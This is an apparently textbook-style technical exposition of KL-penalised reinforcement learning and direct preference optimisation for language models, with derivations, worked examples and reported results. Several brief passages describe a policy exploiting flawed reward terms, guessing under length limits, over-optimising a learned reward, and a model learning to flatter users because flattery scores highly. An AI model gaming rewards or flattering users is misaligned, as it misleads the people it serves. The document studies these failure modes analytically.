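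Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, formulated text generation as a token-level MDP and published a software library based on it. They used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ and treated $\gamma = 1$ as the bandit setting. When they used PPO to train a model to continue film reviews positively, increasing $\gamma$ to 1 raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.65, but also raised perplexity (which is higher for less natural text) from 33.8 to 41.0. They took this as evidence for the token-level formulation. But the two runs had different objectives, so the result shows an effect of the discount and doesn't show that tokens are a better unit of action than whole responses.

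### What designers can still choose

In the standard set-up, the state is the full text, the set of actions is the whole vocabulary, and rewards are not discounted. Yang and colleagues regard this as a reasonable default that designers are free to change.

The unit of action can be larger or smaller. Some systems block tokens that would break the grammar of a programming language, which shrinks the set of actions and guarantees well-formed output. Others replace tokens with learned, more compact actions, though researchers have tested these only on models of moderate size. *SeeUPO* (2026) treats each turn of a conversation as one action.

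Designers can also shorten the state by summarising earlier text or erasing finished reasoning. This saves computation, but if the reward depends on something no longer in the state, the Markov property fails.

The reward also depends on which parts of the response are scored. If a program checks only the final answer, a correct answer gets the same score whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. Scoring individual steps can distinguish the two but requires careful annotation. Many developers also add terms for length or format, and Yang and colleagues warn that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit.

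A language model also ends its own episode by choosing the end token, whereas a game ends according to its rules. The length of a response therefore depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to control it, including gradual penalties for long responses and a method called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response above a limit and lowers the limit during training. Even if a designer sets such a limit to save computation, it becomes part of the objective. For example, under a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct solution that takes 5,000 receives zero reward, so the best policy may be to guess.

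## What does a penalty for leaving the reference model change?

Without a penalty, the best policy for each prompt puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. A help-desk model trained to that limit would give everyone who typed the same question the same answer, the one the reward model scored highest. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model that training starts from. The best policy then reweights the reference model's distribution, and the Bellman equation takes a form that some training and decoding methods use directly.

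### The objective and its solution

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For the responses to a prompt $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The penalised objective, with $r(x,y)$ as the score of the finished response, is

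$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta > 0$ is a price: each unit of divergence costs $\beta$ units of reward.

To find the best policy, put both terms under one sum:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the denominators don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns them into a distribution,

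$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the other term is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and its value is $\beta \log Z(x)$. Any other policy falls short of this value by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* to treat optimisation as a sampling problem.

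The formula multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{(r - r')/\beta}$, where $r$ and $r'$ are their scores. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 0.23 multiplies these odds by about ten. Adding $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the extra factor cancels in $Z(x)$, so it doesn't matter that the zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. The scale of the rewards does matter, unlike in an ordinary MDP, because doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$. A response that the reference model never produces keeps probability zero, however high its score.

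### The soft Bellman equation

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the penalty splits into a sum:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the token-level and sequence-level penalties agree when there is no discount. Their version of PPO subtracts each token's share of the penalty from that token's reward.

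Backward induction then works much as it did for the help desk. Let $V(s)$ be the soft value, the best attainable expected reward minus penalty from $s$ onwards, with $V = 0$ after the end. Let $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text with token $a$ appended. In each state the policy has to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

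This is the problem just solved, with tokens in place of responses and $Q$ in place of $r$. Its solution is

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}.$$

The formula for $V$ is the soft Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over actions with a smooth average. This average approaches the maximum as $\beta$ goes to zero and the reference model's plain average as $\beta$ grows. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits the soft Bellman equations to Ziebart and colleagues (2008).

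Take a language with two tokens, A and B, and responses of exactly two tokens. The reference model picks each token with probability 0.5, so each of the four responses has probability 0.25. The response BB earns $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, the others earn 0, and $\beta = 1$. Working backwards gives

$$V(\text{B}) = \log(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 5) = \log 3, \qquad V(\text{A}) = \log(0.5 + 0.5) = 0,$$

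$$V(\text{start}) = \log(0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3) = \log 2.$$

The best policy chooses B first with probability $0.5 \times 3/2 = 0.75$ and then chooses B again with probability $0.5 \times 5/3 \approx 0.833$, so BB has probability 0.625. The whole-response formula gives the same probability, since $Z = 0.25 \times (1 + 1 + 1 + 5) = 2$ and $0.25 \times 5/2 = 0.625$.

| $\beta$ | Probability of BB | Expected reward | KL divergence | Soft value at the start |
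|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 1.609 | 1.386 | 1.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.893 | 1.437 | 0.928 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.006 | 0.313 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.687 | 0.074 | 0.539 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.402 | 0 | 0.402 |

In every row, the soft value equals the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. The table also shows diminishing returns. Moving from the reference model to the optimum for $\beta = 1$ raises the expected reward by 0.60 and the divergence by 0.31. Moving from there to a deterministic policy raises the expected reward by another 0.60 but the divergence by another 1.07.

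### Values from the reference model alone

Dividing the soft Bellman equation by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives

$$e^{V(s)/\beta} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\, e^{V(s')/\beta}.$$

Unlike the ordinary optimality equation, this one is linear, in the quantities $e^{V/\beta}$. Control theorists call such problems linearly solvable. Substituting the equation into itself until the end of the response leaves

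$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big|\, s \,\big],$$

where the average is over the reference model's own completions of the text $s$. Someone who wants the soft value of an unfinished response can let the reference model finish it many times and average the exponentiated scores, without having found the best policy first.

When $\beta$ is small, rare successes dominate that average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The true soft value is about 0.116. But about 90% of batches of 1,000 completions contain no success, so they give an estimate of 0.

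The shortcut also requires deterministic transitions. If a user's reply is random, then $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The average is taken outside the logarithm because the policy can reweight its own tokens but not the user's, so the equation is no longer linear.

Papers write these equations in several ways. Rafailov and colleagues fold the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$ into the Q-function, so that $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$. This changes the Q-values but not the soft values. In the example, starting with B has a Q-value of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ in the notation above and $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in theirs. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also divides everything by $\beta$, so its Q-function is $Q/\beta + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the notation above. This conversion is easy to get wrong. *Bellman-Consistent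 Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) prints it as $Q + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which matches the paper's other equations only for $\beta = 1$.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. In the two-token example, the prior gives each response 0.25, the evidence favours BB by five to one over any other response, and the posterior for BB is 0.625. Since training lowers $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, it amounts to variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a posterior with the closest distribution one can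 represent.

The idea is older than language models. Korbak and colleagues trace it to control as inference (reviewed by Levine in 2018), which treats decision-making as inference in a probabilistic model of the agent, its preferences and its environment. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole trajectories and notes that it is mathematically the same as the usual justification for variational inference. Ziebart's maximum-entropy learning is closely related. With a uniform reference over $K$ actions, the KL divergence equals $\log K$ minus the policy's entropy, so penalising the divergence is the same as rewarding entropy.

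Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that plain reward maximisation would collapse the model onto the top-scoring texts even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the search missed nothing. Methods that minimise a different divergence from a target distribution give comparable results, though they don't amount to reinforcement learning. The authors infer that the benefit comes from minimising the divergence rather than from maximising reward.

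The argument holds for the unpenalised objective. It is less convincing against MDPs in general, because the penalised problem still has states, values and a Bellman equation, and both descriptions lead to the same $\pi^*$. But the penalty, unlike an ordinary reward $r(s,a)$, depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the best policy is generally no longer deterministic.

The Bayesian reading is more useful for diagnosis, because it separates choosing the target distribution from reaching it. If a model flatters its users because the reward model scores flattery highly, then the target $\pi^*$ is itself flattering, and a better optimiser will only reach it sooner. The reading also covers strict rules such as banning a word. One can set the evidence to zero for every text that contains the word, which leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

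But the evidence isn't observed, and its strength depends on $\beta$, which the developer chooses. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such choices. They also don't explain why, in earlier experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests one explanation. If the reference model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum for a given $\beta$ raises the mean score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Real training runs may not stay close to these optima.

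### Steering a model without retraining it

One can sample from the posterior without training a new policy. The simplest way is to draw responses from the reference model until one is accepted, with acceptance probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the two-token example, BB is always accepted and the other responses are accepted one time in five, so sampling takes 2.5 attempts on average. For long responses, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length. A popular alternative is to draw $N$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the best reward attainable at each level of divergence and finds experimentally that this best-of-$N$ method comes close to it.

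Value-guided decoding applies the token-level formula instead. The reference model proposes next tokens, a separate value network scores the text each would produce, and the decoder multiplies each token's probability by $e^{V/\beta}$. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take too long, so methods such as the one in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) score only the reference model's few most likely tokens.

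A decoder's choices can depend on whether its value network estimates expected rewards or soft values. Suppose that two continuations are equally likely under the reference model, with $\beta = 0.1$. One always leads to a reward of 0.5. The other leads to 1 with probability 0.1 under the reference model, and to 0 otherwise. Their expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, so a decoder that uses expected rewards favours the safe continuation by about 55 to 1. Their soft values are 0.5 and 0.77, so the best policy favours the risky one by about 15 to 1. The risk is small for this policy because it will also steer every later token towards success.

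Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier decoding methods for using the expected reward in this way. Their method, Q♯, learns the distribution of rewards the reference model obtains when it completes each partial text. To collect data, it generates text with the guided policy up to a random point, lets the reference model finish it, and records the reward. For right-or-wrong tasks, the network only has to predict the probability of success. The network's target stays fixed during training, unlike a PPO critic's, and the same network works for any $\beta$.

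Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Pretrained models tend to learn the shortcut of picking one of the $d$ branches at random and following it, which succeeds with probability $1/d$. Models trained with REINFORCE never exceeded that level, while Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy. However, one of the criticised methods did about as well as Q♯, so the puzzle is stronger evidence for guidance by values in general than for soft values in particular. On grade-school maths problems, Q♯ had higher accuracy and a smaller divergence from the reference model than the earlier methods. Zhou and colleagues also report that a value network with 1 billion parameters could improve a language model with 70 billion.

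A value network trained only on the reference model's responses may be inaccurate on the unfamiliar text that guidance produces. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the network in rounds. Each round samples four responses per prompt, fits the network to their final scores, and uses the guided model to generate data for the next round. The network is fitted to plain expected rewards, not soft values. In a test on 300 multi-turn dialogues, GPT-4 as judge preferred the guided responses to those of the original model 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In a separate test with 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, guidance raised the share of safe responses from 65 to 86 per cent for a model whose safety training had been removed. The method requires extra computation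 for every response, and it can't find good answers that the original model is unlikely to write.

Small errors in the values can also add up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with three equally likely tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, where any response without a *c* is acceptable. A perfect decoder would choose *a* and *b* equally often. If the value network overrates every text that ends in *a* by 10 per cent, the decoder picks *a* with probability 0.524 at each step. The excess is hard to notice over 100 tokens. Over 10,000, the decoder writes about 238 too many *a* tokens, nearly five standard deviations above the expected number, and its output distribution barely overlaps with the correct one.

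Their remedy, VGB, sometimes deletes the last token instead of adding one. Generation becomes a random walk up and down the tree of partial texts. The walk's probabilities are set so that, in the long run, the finished responses follow $\pi^*$ even if the values of the partial texts are somewhat wrong. VGB produced more accurate distributions than simpler decoders when generating nested brackets and test cases for Python code. Its drawback is that it writes many tokens it later discards.

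### Q-learning with a language model

Ordinary Q-learning has an awkward start with language models, because a pretrained model supplies probabilities and not Q-values. The soft Bellman equation connects the two. Rearranged, it says

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

so a policy and a value function together determine a Q-function. (DPO rests on the whole-response version of the same rearrangement.)

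Brown and colleagues build their algorithm, KLQ, on this equation. They define the Q-function by the right-hand side, replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training and adding an output layer for $V$. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the logarithm is zero and nothing from pretraining is lost. They then fit the Q-function to a blend of observed rewards and bootstrapped values, which changes the policy too. They prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO that penalises each new policy for leaving the previous one.

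In experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model on summaries and single-turn dialogue, KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards at similar divergences, as one would expect from the proof. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength tested, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, so this result needs a larger test.

Yuan and colleagues dispense with the value layer and the bootstrapping. When one writes the rearranged equation for every token of a response and adds the lines up, the intermediate values cancel:

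$$V(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - r(x,y) = 0.$$

In the two-token example, BB gives $\log 2 + \log 2.5 - \log 5 = 0$ and AA gives $\log 2 + \log 0.5 - 0 = 0$. The equation holds for every response, whichever policy wrote it. Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation (TBRM) replaces $\pi^*$ with the current model, squares the left-hand side and trains the network to make the square small. It computes $V(x)$ from the logits, the raw numbers, one per token, that a language model converts into probabilities. TBRM needs no critic and can learn from a single response per prompt. Yuan and colleagues prove that it approaches the optimum even with off-policy data, provided that the network can represent the optimal values and the data cover the states that good policies visit.

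They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 17,400 maths problems. With four responses per prompt, the larger model solved 30.5 per cent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with TBRM and 28.9 per cent when trained with GRPO. Across two model sizes, six benchmarks and two baselines with matching numbers of responses, TBRM was ahead in 16 comparisons, level in four and behind in four, which is more mixed than the abstract's claim that it consistently outperforms PPO and GRPO. With one response per prompt, it used a third less memory than PPO. These results suggest that a value-based method can match the standard ones while being simpler.

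Li's follow-up subtracts from each response's residual the average residual of the other responses to the same prompt. Because $V(x)$ is the same for all of them, it cancels, along with any error in estimating it. On a game where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 74 to 84 per cent. The success rate for single attempts rose only from 55 to 56 per cent.

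### The penalty in reasoning training

Methods for training models to reason still included the penalty in 2025 and 2026. The GRPO objective that Yuan and colleagues describe subtracts it in the loss, separately from the reward, and TBRM and Li's variant are built around it. These are academic experiments on small models, and they don't show what the largest developers do.

Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.002. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The best policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. For $\beta = 1$, a success rate of 40 per cent rises to 64 per cent. For $\beta = 0.1$, a success rate of one in a thousand rises to 96 per cent. For $\beta = 0.002$, the factor is about $10^{217}$, so the best policy is in effect the reference model with its wrong answers removed. If the reference model succeeds 1 per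 cent of the time, removing its wrong answers produces a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ and a penalty of about 0.009.

Such a small penalty can still discourage collapse onto a single solution. If the reference model gives a correct 1,000-token solution an average probability of 0.82 per token, a policy that always wrote exactly that solution would have a divergence of about 200 and lose 0.4 of reward. A tiny $\beta$ therefore barely limits the success rate, but it favours keeping the reference model's variety of correct solutions.

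Developers who drop the penalty save the memory and computation needed to run the reference model alongside the one in training, and they may lose little by doing so. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the divergence reached a threshold, and adds that PPO already restrains each update. But PPO restrains each update relative to the previous policy, so many small updates can still lead far from the reference model. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, call the penalty critical because it limits forgetting and the exploitation of faulty rewards. The 2023 evidence comes from training on human preferences, and the comparisons of TBRM with PPO and GRPO can't show whether the penalty matters for reasoning, because the algorithms differ in more than the penalty.

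## How can preferences train a policy without a separate reward model?

Training on human comparisons usually involves fitting a reward model, then training the language model to score highly on it under a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), combines these two stages. DPO uses the formula for the policy that maximises reward under this penalty to turn the reward model's loss into a loss on the language model itself. Training then resembles classification, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training.

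### From the best policy to a loss

The best policy under a KL penalty is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term needs only the probabilities that two models give to one response, which are easy to compute. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too large to compute. However, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. This gives each response a score, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, known as the implicit reward. DPO inserts it into the usual reward-model loss,

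$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and adjusts the language model to minimise this loss over the collected comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Writing the reward in this form loses no generality. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function puts it in this form, and because that term depends only on the prompt, subtracting it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

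In the earlier two-token example, $\beta = 1$ and the reward is $\ln 5$ for BB and 0 for the other three responses. The best policy gives BB a probability of 0.625 and AA 0.125, while the reference model gives each 0.25. The implicit rewards are therefore $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.916$ for BB and $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.693$ for AA. Each is $\ln 2$ below the true reward, so the margin of BB over AA equals the true difference, $\ln 5 \approx 1.609$.

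For a single comparison, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

As in reward-model training, the factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

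### The derivation token by token

The derivation above treats a whole response as one action. In a 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues reached the same loss from the token-level view. In the notation of the previous section, the soft Bellman equation gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

for each token. Adding this up over a response cancels the intermediate values, as in reward shaping with $V$ as the potential, and gives the equation behind TBRM:

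$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V(x),$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the total reward. Since $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, this is the earlier equation again, but it now also covers rewards that arrive in the middle of a response. In the two-token example, the terms are as follows.

| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
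| BB | 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 1.609 |
| BA | 0.405 | −1.099 | −0.693 | 0 |
| AB | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |
| AA | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | 0 |

In every row, the sum is below the true reward by $V(\text{start}) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

Besides the Bradley-Terry model, the derivation needs four assumptions. Transitions must be deterministic, because random transitions leave a term that doesn't cancel. The two responses must share a prompt, so that $V(x)$ is the same for both. They must be complete, so that the value at the end is zero. For example, the unfinished texts "A" and "B" both have a reward of 0 so far, but their terms differ by $\ln 3$ because B has a higher value. Finally, the policy must be optimal. A model in training satisfies the equation only for the reward that its own probabilities imply, which may not be the reward behind the annotators' choices.

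### Is a language model a Q-function?

In the 2024 paper subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function", Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions and optimal soft Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level process. Computing Q-values from rewards takes backward induction from the ends of the tree. Recovering a reward is easier and only requires subtracting the next state's value from the Q-value. A language model's logits, multiplied by $\beta$, can therefore serve as the Q-values of some reward function (the paper includes $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the Q-function).

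But this is true of any language model, however bad. For a policy $\pi$, let each token earn the reward $\beta \log \big(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\big)$. Working backwards from the end, the soft value of every state is

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \beta \log 1 = 0,$$

and the best policy is $\pi$ itself. Even a network with random weights is optimal for a reward of this kind. The claim therefore describes how one can represent a policy. It doesn't show that the learned token scores are right for the reward the annotators had in mind.

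A few comparisons also cannot determine the token terms. Suppose the data compare only BB with AA, and training produces a policy that gives BB a probability of 0.40, AA 0.08, BA 0.50 and AB 0.02. BB is five times as likely as AA, so this policy predicts the comparisons as well as the true optimum does. But its token terms for BB are 0.59 and −0.12, while the optimum's are 0.405 and 0.511. The negative term makes the second B look like a mistake, even though there is no reward without it. Exact preferences between all four responses would determine a unique policy and unique token terms.

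Rafailov and colleagues looked at token scores in Pythia 2.8B, which they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 dollars and the position from entry level to management. The implicit rewards changed for the altered words but barely for the others. Two further examples gave similar results. The paper presents this as qualitative evidence, and three examples can't show how often such scores are wrong.

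Rafailov and colleagues also tested a prediction about search. Rearranging the sum above shows that $\beta \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ equals the reward plus $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, minus a constant for the prompt. Searching for probable responses under the best policy therefore favours responses that have both a high reward and a high probability under the reference model. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, using five beams instead of one raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries grew much longer and won less often, which they interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward. A model trained with PPO showed a similar decline beyond two beams, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. The gain from five beams fits the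 theory for whole responses but doesn't test the scores of individual tokens.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. Suppose again that the data compare only BB with AA, and that training produces a policy with probabilities of 0.05 for BB, 0.01 for AA, 0.01 for BA and 0.93 for AB. BB is still five times as likely as AA, so the loss is as low as it can be. Yet the policy nearly always writes AB, which has a reward of zero. Its expected reward minus KL penalty is about −1.0, compared with 0.40 for the reference model and 0.69 for the best policy.

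This policy implies that AB has a reward 2.9 higher than BB, which no comparison supports. A separate reward model's score for AB would also be a guess. But in the two-stage method, the policy generates its own responses during training, and the KL penalty applies to them. If the reward model's scores all lay between 0 and $\ln 5$, every response would end up between a fifth and five times as likely as it was under the reference model. DPO has no such safeguard for responses outside the dataset.

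Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite Song and colleagues' proof that offline methods such as DPO need data with wider coverage for this reason. They doubt that coverage fully explains the gap between offline and online methods, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close it. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. For each prompt, it adds a penalty to the loss based on the response the reference model produces when it always chooses the most likely next token. Ordinary DPO uses this response only if it is in the dataset.

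### Why preferred answers can become less likely

In the last example, the probability of BB fell from 0.25 to 0.05 even though annotators preferred it. The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so if the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 5, the loss still decreases. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that this happens in practice, with the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses dropping sharply during training and on test data.

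Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation based on the reference model. Averaged over its own samples, the implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

This average is zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before running DPO. Those responses then resemble the reference model's samples, so on average their probability has to fall. In an experiment without this initial fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred responses stayed above zero. Even when the average is negative, a particular response can still have a positive implicit reward. In the two-token example, the average is −0.29 at the optimum, but BB's implicit reward is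 0.916.

The initial fine-tuning isn't the only cause. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on one prompt at a time, with two possible answers of one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. These figures are averages over ten prompts at the lowest point of training. Models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning gave similar results.

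Training a language model on a single comparison can make the preferred answer less likely. This couldn't happen if each answer had its own adjustable logit, but a language model computes all its logits from the same internal state, by taking the dot product of that state with a vector for each token. Suppose each vector has one coordinate for negation and one for bluntness, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (1, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 2). Training to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors, which is (0, 1) because the negation they share cancels. A unit step in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 1 and the logit of "Yes" by 2, so after enough steps "Yes" is the most likely answer.

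Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They then scored how similar the model's internal states were for the two responses in each pair and removed the pairs with the highest scores from the data. This prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred responses. Developers therefore can't judge from a falling loss whether DPO has made a model safer, and have to test its responses.

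### Offline and online training

DPO looked at least as good as reinforcement learning in its first tests, which used models with up to 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's did so 57 per cent of the time. Human raters who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. When the same two models summarised news articles, DPO beat the reference summaries 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent.

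Later work compared training on a fixed dataset (offline) with training on responses that the model generates as it learns (online). DPO works with either. In online DPO, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model or an automatic check picks a good one and a bad one, and the model trains on that pair with the DPO loss.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the responses receives the latest parameters. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which solved 47.4 per cent of the problems in the Math500 benchmark. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7 per cent, and DPO with updates every 100 training steps raised it to 58.9 per cent. Fully online DPO and GRPO both scored between 58 and 59 per cent. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following with GPT-4 as judge,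 offline DPO won 53.2 per cent of comparisons, DPO with updates every ten steps won 81.6 per cent, fully online DPO won 83.1 per cent and GRPO won 75.2 per cent.

Fresh responses therefore made a large difference, while the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less. The responses didn't have to be completely fresh, so developers can generate many of them in parallel. A separate reward model can't explain the gap between offline and online DPO here, because both used the same source of labels. All these results come from one starting model.

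The main argument for training offline is its lower cost. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses offline DPO to train agents that research questions on the web, where each attempt involves many searches. The model makes several attempts at each task, and each of the two best is paired with each of the two worst, giving four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

### Why a separate reward model can help

In theory, training a separate reward model first should not produce a better policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method and DPO have the same solution if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies can imply, the optimisation is exact, and the policy class contains the optimum. A reward model trained on comparisons also can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons do.

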